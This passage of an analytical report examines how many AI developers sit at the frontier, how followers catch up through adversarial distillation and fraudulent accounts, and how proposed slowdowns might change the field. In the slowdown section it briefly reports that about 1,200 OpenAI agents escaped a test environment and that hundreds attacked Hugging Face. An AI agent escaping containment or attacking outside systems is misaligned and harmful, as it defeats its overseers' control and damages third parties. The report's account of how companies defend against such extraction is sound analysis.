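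The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the four-point gap between first and third place in September equals three to four months of progress. By that threshold, there were two frontier developers.

A slightly wider definition of the frontier includes more developers. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on the researchers' own scale, equivalent to four to five months of progress. The ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The researchers judged that several leading developers were within a year of each other, and more likely within a few months.

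Rankings can also change quickly. In the same paper, GPT-5 scores 2.65, Grok 4 2.51 and Claude Opus 4 2.26, which puts Grok 4 about three months behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 eight to nine months behind. Based on these models, a six-month limit would have counted xAI but not Anthropic. However, Opus 4 was not Anthropic's newest model when the paper appeared, and within a year Anthropic was sharing the lead.

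A third count is based on compute. Epoch AI names five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI then, so a developer's compute does not translate directly into its place on the capability index. But a developer outside this group would struggle to lead for long if the largest training runs keep growing.

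| What the count measures | Date | Threshold | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | Mid-2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 |
| The same, plus developers that needed less compute | Late 2026 | About GPT-4's level | At least 16 |
| Total compute available | Late 2025 | The leading group | 5 |
| Capability index | September 2026 | Within 4 points of the best | 2 |

### How far behind the followers are

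Most of the other developers are Chinese or publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many fit both descriptions. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured how well models perform on cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Smaller models that run on a personal computer are also close behind. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

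*Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the lag of both Chinese and open-weight models on the general index has stayed roughly constant, and attributes this to a compute gap that has not changed much either. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Followers that lag by only some months with so little compute get much more out of each dollar.

They do so partly by learning from others. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, some using several times less training compute.

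Even so, followers rarely take the lead. A new training run may last three months, while the leaders keep improving. Leaders can read followers' published research just as followers can read theirs, and leaders pay more for staff. Epoch AI concludes that better efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in compute, but says the evidence is limited.

The lag may grow, because American companies are building data centres far faster than Chinese ones can. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may already be widening. Benchmarks could also understate it, since followers may tune their models to the tests and leaders may withhold their best models from outside testing.

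### Who came in, who left and why

Several of the developers on these lists were founded by people who had left another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI that year. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The last two companies each raised at least a billion dollars before releasing a product, which suggests that money was easier to find than experience.

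Inflection is the clearest example of a developer leaving the market. It trained two models at about the 10²⁵ threshold, and in 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff and paid to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals that year with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI. The whiskey trust's purchases drew more distillers into the industry. Payments like these could also encourage researchers to found companies in the hope of selling them, but there is no evidence yet of how many have done so.

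xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. This removed a separate company but not a developer, since SpaceXAI still trains its own models and has the world's largest known AI data centre. Meta has changed course without leaving. It reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large open-weight model, while still working on it, and turned towards closed models.

There were no high profits to attract these firms when they entered. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic expected expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors funded these firms in the hope of later profits. Entrants in the earlier cartel histories could see the high price they wanted to benefit from, whereas an AI start-up has to guess how large the market will be and how many rivals will remain.

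Some entrants found customers without competing at the frontier. Video generation brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be competing on price instead of capability, and their models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Governments and founders' convictions also influence who builds models and whether they publish them. Few of the sources record what founders expected to earn, so it is hard to judge how much each motive matters.

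Followers have earned modest revenue so far. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A model also loses value quickly as other developers match it, so a developer that entered cheaply has to keep spending on better models or find something else to sell.

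## How far distillation lowers the cost of catching up

A follower can read a leader's research, hire its staff and train on the outputs of its model. Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The dispute is about "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer trains on a rival's outputs without permission, often in breach of the rival's terms of use.

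### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student's developer first writes questions, which determine the skills the student will gain. It sends the questions to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, which is easy when a computer can check them, for example by running code. It then trains the student on the rest until the student tends to give the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student also does better on similar questions outside the training set.

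The student model has usually been pre-trained already, so distillation does not remove the cost of pre-training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, explains that the result depends on how many outputs the student's developer can obtain and how much compute it has to train on them.

In the original form of distillation, which dates from 2015, the student model was trained on the probability that the teacher model assigned to every possible answer, whereas a rival firm gets only the teacher's text. The most useful text is the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information that the final answer omits. For example, a student trained only on the answer "17" to a mathematics problem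 learns little about how to solve the next one.

### What the follower avoids paying for

Leading developers have no better model to copy, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning. They give a model a goal, let it try many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times reprinted.

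Much of that compute goes on failed attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries, its developer must generate about 200 attempts to get one good solution to train on. A teacher that solves the same problem half the time needs about two. The follower pays for those two answers and some training, and avoids the leader's long search.

The *Economist* article cites an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had produced. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to a study published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

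That is a large gain, but DeepSeek had advantages that a firm copying a rival would lack. It owned the teacher, so it could collect as many answers as it liked, with nothing hidden. Mathematics also suits distillation because answers are easy to check. The student still got more than half the questions wrong, so the test shows that distillation can greatly improve a weak model, but not that it can produce a frontier model.

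Distillation can also work badly. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, found that increasing a mid-sized model's imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) barely changed its scores on tests of knowledge, coding and school mathematics. The student model had picked up its teacher's style and tone but little of its ability. The most likely reason for the different results is that the earlier student models were trained mostly on ordinary chatbot answers, while DeepSeek's were trained on long solutions written out by the teacher model.

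Followers can also use a teacher to make their own reinforcement learning cheaper. The teacher can write the exercises or mark the student's attempts, which saves the developer from building a marking system.

### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, in some cases with help from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

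Anthropic made further accusations later in the year. It told senators that the technology company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

| Accusation | Firm | Volume claimed | Main skills targeted |
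|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, marking answers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, use of software tools |
| Mid-2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | Not listed |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million messages | Software engineering, long tasks |
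| September 2026 | All five firms | Over 180 million messages | Mostly as for Alibaba |

The totals suggest a large increase, but its size is hard to determine. Anthropic's count for Alibaba rose more than fivefold between the letter and the September report, and the two may cover some of the same months. Either the first count was incomplete or an exchange and a message are different units. Alibaba also accounts for more than four-fifths of the September total.

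The number of messages is a poor guide to what a follower gained from them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, calls the likely effect of the February campaigns "very mixed". It notes that most distillation uses a model to clean up existing data, and that nobody outside the accused firms knows how much other use went undetected. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own mathematics test.

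Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it competes with these firms and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. Rapid Chinese progress could suggest that the restrictions have failed, but Anthropic argues that this progress depends in large part on capabilities taken from American models. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its own training data. In April, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, noted that the three companies had not yet produced evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on distillation.

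The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. These answers are some evidence of distillation, but a model could also pick them up from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the internet, without anyone having distilled another model on purpose.

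The Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The denials and the accusations may both be true, because a firm could have distilled Claude on a large scale and still have made most of its progress in other ways.

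### How many months distillation is worth

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, whose reasoning is described in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese firms rent abroad. Given how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

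80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* equates this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four. In the earlier example, a follower that could match a year-old model for $25 million would need about $6 million with distillation.

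The 13-month estimate is uncertain, but Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. With their average value for k, the gain from extra compute, 16 times the compute is worth 0.168 × ln 16, or about 0.47 points on their scale. The leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, so the lead should be about 10 months. The values of k for individual generations of Llama models give leads of 6 to 13 months, which puts the institute's figure at the top of the range. Even this check assumes that all the compute went into training one model.

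There is even less evidence for the figure of 6.5 months. In its experiments, DeepSeek taught its own small models and had full access to the teacher model. Followers have since turned to coding and long tasks.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four months to 14. The match does not by itself confirm the estimate, because anything else that helped Chinese developers would also have narrowed the gap. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, espionage, training exercises bought from the leaders' suppliers, and domestic talent and data. If those account for part of the roughly seven months gained, distillation accounts for less.

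ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from following, since they can buy the same training exercises a few months later at a fraction of the price. It also thinks the true lag is about nine months, because American developers delay releasing their best models. These two views are hard to reconcile with the institute's figures. If compute alone implies a lag of 13 months and the real lag is nine, all the ways of catching up together save only four months, less than the 6.5 that ChinaTalk attributes to following.

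Other estimates are somewhat lower. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation, so distillation may save slightly less than that. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning but are not the main source of Chinese progress. Together, the estimates suggest that distillation saves a follower several months, though the evidence is too thin to say whether it saves three months or seven.

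### A barrier that incumbents raise together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum since about April 2026 to detect distillation. Like the Ticino road builders with their asphalt, each leader controls something that followers want, and sharing information helps the leaders keep it from outsiders. The companies cite security, because a distilled model may lack the safeguards that stop the original from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also have commercial reasons. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that OpenAI has warned the American government that distillation reduces AI companies' revenue and multiplies competing products.

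The developers have reason to act together because a distiller needs only one good teacher. Suppose three leaders have equally good models and a distiller will spend 6 on answers. The rival it creates will cost each leader 5 in lost profit. If all three sell to it, each earns 2 and loses 5. A leader that refuses while the others sell gives up its 2 and still loses the 5. If all three refuse, nobody loses anything, but any one of them could gain 1 by selling alone, earning 6 and losing 5. Cartel members face the same temptation to cheat, and in both cases it grows with the number of firms.

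Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their defences despite this temptation. Each may expect to bear enough of the damage itself, or care enough about the safety risk, to do so. Neither company now shows users its models' full reasoning, and both use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation.

Anthropic has said that its measures cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but that the measures may not work for long. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic's figure can cover only the collection it detects.

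Even a fall of that size would leave followers with a good deal of data. The five firms collected about 36 million messages a month, so a fall of 90 to 99% would leave between 0.36 and 3.6 million. At those rates, they would need between a week and just over two months to gather 800,000 messages, the number of examples in DeepSeek's test. Without the reasoning, though, each message would be less useful for training a student model.

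Hiding a model's reasoning protects its skills best when the answer is a single number. When a model writes software, the finished code and many of its steps remain visible, and a follower can run tests to see which code works. Resellers can also gather conversations from ordinary customers, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a short summary. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

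Raising this barrier costs the incumbents money. According to the *Economist* article, Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue. Some customers also have to change their software, because Anthropic now rejects requests that return Claude's encrypted reasoning with an altered version of the conversation that produced it. Anthropic says distillers commonly make such changes, but some honest developers evidently make them too. Competition law can also be an obstacle. In April, the three companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what American antitrust rules allowed.

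Tom's Hardware reported in November that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. At about the same time, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, so a longer lag would not by itself show that the defences against distillation were working.

The barrier may be highest for the smallest followers. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers need distillation more than large technology companies do, because the large companies have data from their other businesses. Alibaba topped the September list, which is evidence against a sharp division between the two groups. But a large company that loses access to Claude still has that data and the money to replace what it was copying.

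### Why copying stops short of the lead

A student model trained to reproduce a teacher model's answers gains ability only from those answers. Its training also starts late, because the follower cannot collect answers until the leader releases its model. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to catch up: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could let it overtake the leaders.

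In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two explanations. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass the leaders. He also acknowledged that the company was falling behind without it. His admission is better evidence that distillation matters than the accusations of American rivals, because he gained nothing by making it.

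Some evidence suggests that a student model can surpass its teacher in a particular skill. In April, a White House memorandum claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. A follower can learn from several teachers, keep only the answers that pass a test and then add reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that no teacher had, but the follower must pay for it, as the leader does.

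The stronger objection is that followers also invent things. DeepSeek developed a widely admired method for reducing models' memory use, and Chinese researchers lead the world in some work on efficiency. Copying could also bring a follower close enough that one good idea would later put it ahead. But leaders can copy followers too, and they have the compute to run more experiments. To overtake them, followers would have to develop ideas faster than leaders do and keep leaders from copying those ideas for long enough to matter. This is possible, but no follower has yet taken the lead on the general index this way.

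Followers seem to be catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that with each generation of models, open models take half as long as before to match the first closed one. If the lag kept halving, it would become very short, but open models would still not pull ahead.

The effect of distillation on the number of frontier developers therefore depends mainly on how close to the best model a developer must be to count. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. A threshold four points below the best model excludes them, however little they cost to develop, while a threshold ten points below would include them, and the count would keep growing as distillation let more firms reach it.

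The firms that depend least on copying may be the most likely to cross the narrower threshold. ByteDance can afford to sell weaker models while it builds its own research, because it earns money elsewhere. An independent developer that fell as far behind could lose its customers and investors before its research produced results.

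## Whether a slowdown by leading AI developers would increase their number

Followers could also catch up if the leaders chose to slow down. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they wanted to slow down, largely because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A slowdown might increase or reduce the number of firms at the frontier, depending on what the leaders limit, how much they slow down and whether followers have to slow down too.

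### The proposals and where they stand

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

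The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. He wrote that pacing progress does not mean halting it.

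Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the idea of a slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law but still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". One principle is a waiting period before developers may use a new frontier model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. The table lists what developers had committed to by early December.

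| Measure | Who has adopted it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing access |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps build the next | Anthropic | 14 days |
| Later pre-training of the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| White House accord on internal controls | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Outside auditor by 31 December, board review by 31 January |

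All of these commitments are voluntary, and no binding pacing agreement exists. The accord's signers met officials on 3 December to set the dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those dates concern audits and controls, not the speed of development. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised. Google has kept releasing models, including four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary.

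The US government exerts some control. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage AI could do in cyberattacks, the White House set up what amounts to a compulsory approval system for frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Any new law will depend on the Congress that sits from January. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses.

### An agreement that may be illegal

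On 18 September, four paying users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They are seeking class-action status, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal deal that will slow improvements to their subscriptions. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public messages that day as acceptance. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

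SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and invoke arbitration. The users opposed this in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court had still not decided whether a few public messages can amount to an agreement.

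American courts automatically condemn some agreements among competitors, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge most others by weighing benefits against harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could class a pacing agreement as an output restriction, in which case a safety argument would probably fail. It might also fail under the more lenient test, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety.

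Felstead points out that to work, a pause needs commitments, verification and consequences for defecting, and that these features also help prove an illegal agreement. Developers that each decide independently to slow down run little legal risk, but they have no agreed way to punish one that speeds up, whereas most cartels could at least secretly punish cheating. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

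Four non-profit organisations want the opposite of what the users want, and in November they asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. An order against those five companies would leave every other developer free to continue, so it would be an unusually clear case of incumbents stopping while outsiders catch up.

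### Why the number might grow by itself

Suppose the leaders held capability at its present level. In the earlier free-entry example, with a profit of 100 a year and an entry cost of 200, five firms enter, and an agreement is stable with up to ten. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year, and the compute needed falls threefold a year by a low estimate. If the entry cost falls at that rate, it is 67 after one year, which leaves room for 15 firms, and 22 after two years, which leaves room for 45. The number of firms would pass the limit of ten within the first year.

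Endogenous sunk costs are another reason to expect entry. If most firms stay away from the frontier because they would have to match rivals' spending, an agreement among developers to stop outspending one another would remove that barrier. The developers would be restricting research while still competing on price, whereas most British cartels restricted price competition but not research.

The most important assumption in the free-entry calculation is that the industry earns 100 a year however old its models become and however many firms sell them. The calculation also assumes that each entrant immediately gets an equal share of that profit, and that the whole cost of entry falls, including salaries. It assumes that methods keep improving even though the leaders have slowed down, and that newcomers can get the chips they need and stop at the same capability as everyone else. It also assumes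 that outsiders do not foresee that too many entrants would end the agreement. If they did, entry would stop at ten firms.

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many whole firms there would be room for.

| Assumption | Now | After one year | After two years | Room for an eleventh firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 15 | 45 | After 9 months |
| Methods stop improving and only chips get cheaper | 5 | 7 | 11 | After 2 years |
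| 40% of the entry cost never falls | 5 | 8 | 10 | After 26 months |
| Half of the entry cost never falls | 5 | 7 | 9 | Never |
| Firms choose quantities and compete | 3 | 6 | 12 | After 22 months |
| Profit halves every year, and outsiders expect this | 5 already in | 5 | 5 | After about 6 years |

Epoch AI's estimate that staff account for 29 to 49% of development costs makes the third and fourth rows plausible. A follower can also cut staff costs by hiring fewer people or paying them less, but probably not threefold every year.

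In the last row, there is no room for a sixth firm until the fifth year. But shrinking profits weaken the agreement among the existing firms, because they have less future profit to lose by breaking it. If profit halves every year, the stability limit falls from ten firms to fewer than two. If a frozen technology quickly lost its value, newcomers would stay out, but the leaders would have a commercial reason to break the freeze.

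The limit of ten also depends on firms taking a year to discover that one of them has broken the agreement. If outside evaluators could detect a breach within a month, the limit would rise to 114, and the number of firms in the original example would not pass it for almost three years. This is a strong argument for Amodei's proposal to put verification first.

### How far the leaders would have to slow down

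Amodei wants slower progress instead of a freeze, and this may not make entry cheaper at all. Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. If the leaders gained g points a year on their scale, instead of about 0.55, the cost of matching the best model would change each year by a factor of

e^((g − 0.297)/0.168) / 1.49,

where 0.297 is the present yearly gain from better methods, 0.168 measures the gain from extra compute and 1.49 allows for cheaper chips. At the present speed, the cost triples each year. At two-thirds of that speed, it stays about the same, and at half the speed it falls by about 40% a year. The break-even point is between 61% and 70% of the present speed for all three generations of Llama models that Ho and colleagues used, so it does not depend much on which one is most representative.

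This calculation assumes that methods keep improving as fast as they do now. If the slowdown slowed improvement in methods as much as everything else, the cost of matching the leaders would not begin to fall until they had slowed to about a quarter of their present speed.

Developers have so far promised much less than either figure. A developer that lost six weeks every year would still move at 88% of full speed, and the cost of matching it would roughly double each year. Anthropic will lose less than that, because it has continued smaller-scale research during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the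 Grand Canyon. There is no reason to expect measures this small to increase entry.

### What followers would lose

In a December analysis, ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese developers. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Following would save them less work if the leaders produced less that was new. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same argument and adds that the models and methods Chinese companies could steal would be less advanced.

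ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in ability multiplies the compute needed, so leaders that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less of their lead than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that a leader that halved its compute would lose about three months of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that American developers would lose part of their lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

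That conclusion concerns who leads, and the number of leading developers could still rise. If the leaders stopped at a fixed level, their last model would probably stay on sale, and followers could keep learning from it. A follower cannot easily pass the leaders by copying them, but it would only need to match them to add to their number. A follower seven months behind would catch up in seven months if it kept up its present speed. It would take longer if it depended on the leaders for methods, but the level it had to reach would stay the same. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore strong evidence against Chinese developers overtaking paused leaders and weaker evidence against more of them catching up.

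Scarce chips are a more serious obstacle, especially in China, though a freeze on the size of training runs would ease the shortage of chips for training. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of frontier training runs that newly sold chips could support now halves each year. If the largest run stopped growing, that number would rise about 2.5-fold a year. But newcomers would gain little if the leaders still bought most of the new chips to serve their customers.

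Newcomers might also make little profit. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, leading developers would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers. Shifting that compute away from research would probably lower prices. The leaders have already paid to train their models, so they can keep selling as long as the price covers their running costs. A newcomer would need a price that also covered its training costs, and its model would be no better than the leaders'.

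### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller firms expect a slowdown to keep them out. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said that a slowdown agreed privately among leading developers would lock in the few that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals that cannot compete on quality can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

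Bellamy is describing a freeze that also binds his own institute. If only the leaders stopped, he would have six months of progress to catch up on, and the leaders would not be moving further ahead in the meantime. The two sides are partly predicting the effects of different rules. A rule that stops every developer at its current level preserves the present ranking, while a ceiling at the leaders' level lets followers catch up. A ban on training runs above a certain size would have some of both effects, because it would stop the leaders from pulling away but might also stop a less efficient follower from catching up.

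Frosst's point about distribution holds even under a ceiling. An AI follower with an equal model might struggle to win over large companies that already use Claude or ChatGPT, as Dow at first struggled to sell its cheaper bromides to druggists. A freeze would stop the follower from overcoming that loyalty in the usual way, by offering something better.

### Four kinds of restraint

Developers could restrain themselves in several ways, which would affect the cost of catching up differently. The table compares four from the proposals.

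| Restraint | Cost of matching the best model | What followers lose | Likely effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Falls every year | New models, but not the last one | Largest rise |
| Cap on compute per training run | Falls by about a third a year | Little | Smaller rise |
| Ban or limit on automated AI research | Probably still rises, but more slowly | Some new methods | Small, unless followers are exempt |
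| Delayed release | Keeps rising | Several months of new models | Probably a fall |

A **capability ceiling** comes closest to the free-entry example, because the level newcomers must reach stays fixed. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that Amodei prefers checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could take it further or deploy it. Followers could reach a checkpoint more cheaply each year, but they would then have to pay for the evidence. Developers might therefore gather at a checkpoint while only the richer ones moved past it.

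A cap on compute would remove the leaders' largest advantage. Models would still improve through better methods, so a newcomer would need those methods as well as enough chips for a training run at the cap. If it could learn the methods cheaply, its costs would fall only as fast as chip prices, as in the second row of the earlier table.

A limit on the share of compute that each firm may use for research works differently. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the developer must publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so 5% of it would equal about 80% of the Chinese total. Followers outside the rule could then use as much compute as the leaders to improve their models, but only if they served few customers. The project intends these limits for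 when AI can do all software engineering, and would adjust them as it measured their effects.

A ban on automated research would stop developers from using AI to improve AI. Most proposals are milder. Another of the AI Futures Project's options would let developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so an exempt Chinese developer could do its research with a better model than the leaders were allowed to use. With Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, the leaders would keep their advantage even if followers were exempt.

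**Delayed release** lets the leading companies improve their models at the same pace but keep them from the public for longer, so followers have nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk calculates that if following saves Chinese developers about six months, holding models back for an extra six months would leave the balance between the US and China about the same. It adds that the real gap might even widen. Published rankings compare only released models, so followers would seem to be catching up. Followers might also sell more while the leaders sold older models, so the number of viable businesses could grow even as fewer firms reached the frontier.

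### Where the comparison with cartels fails

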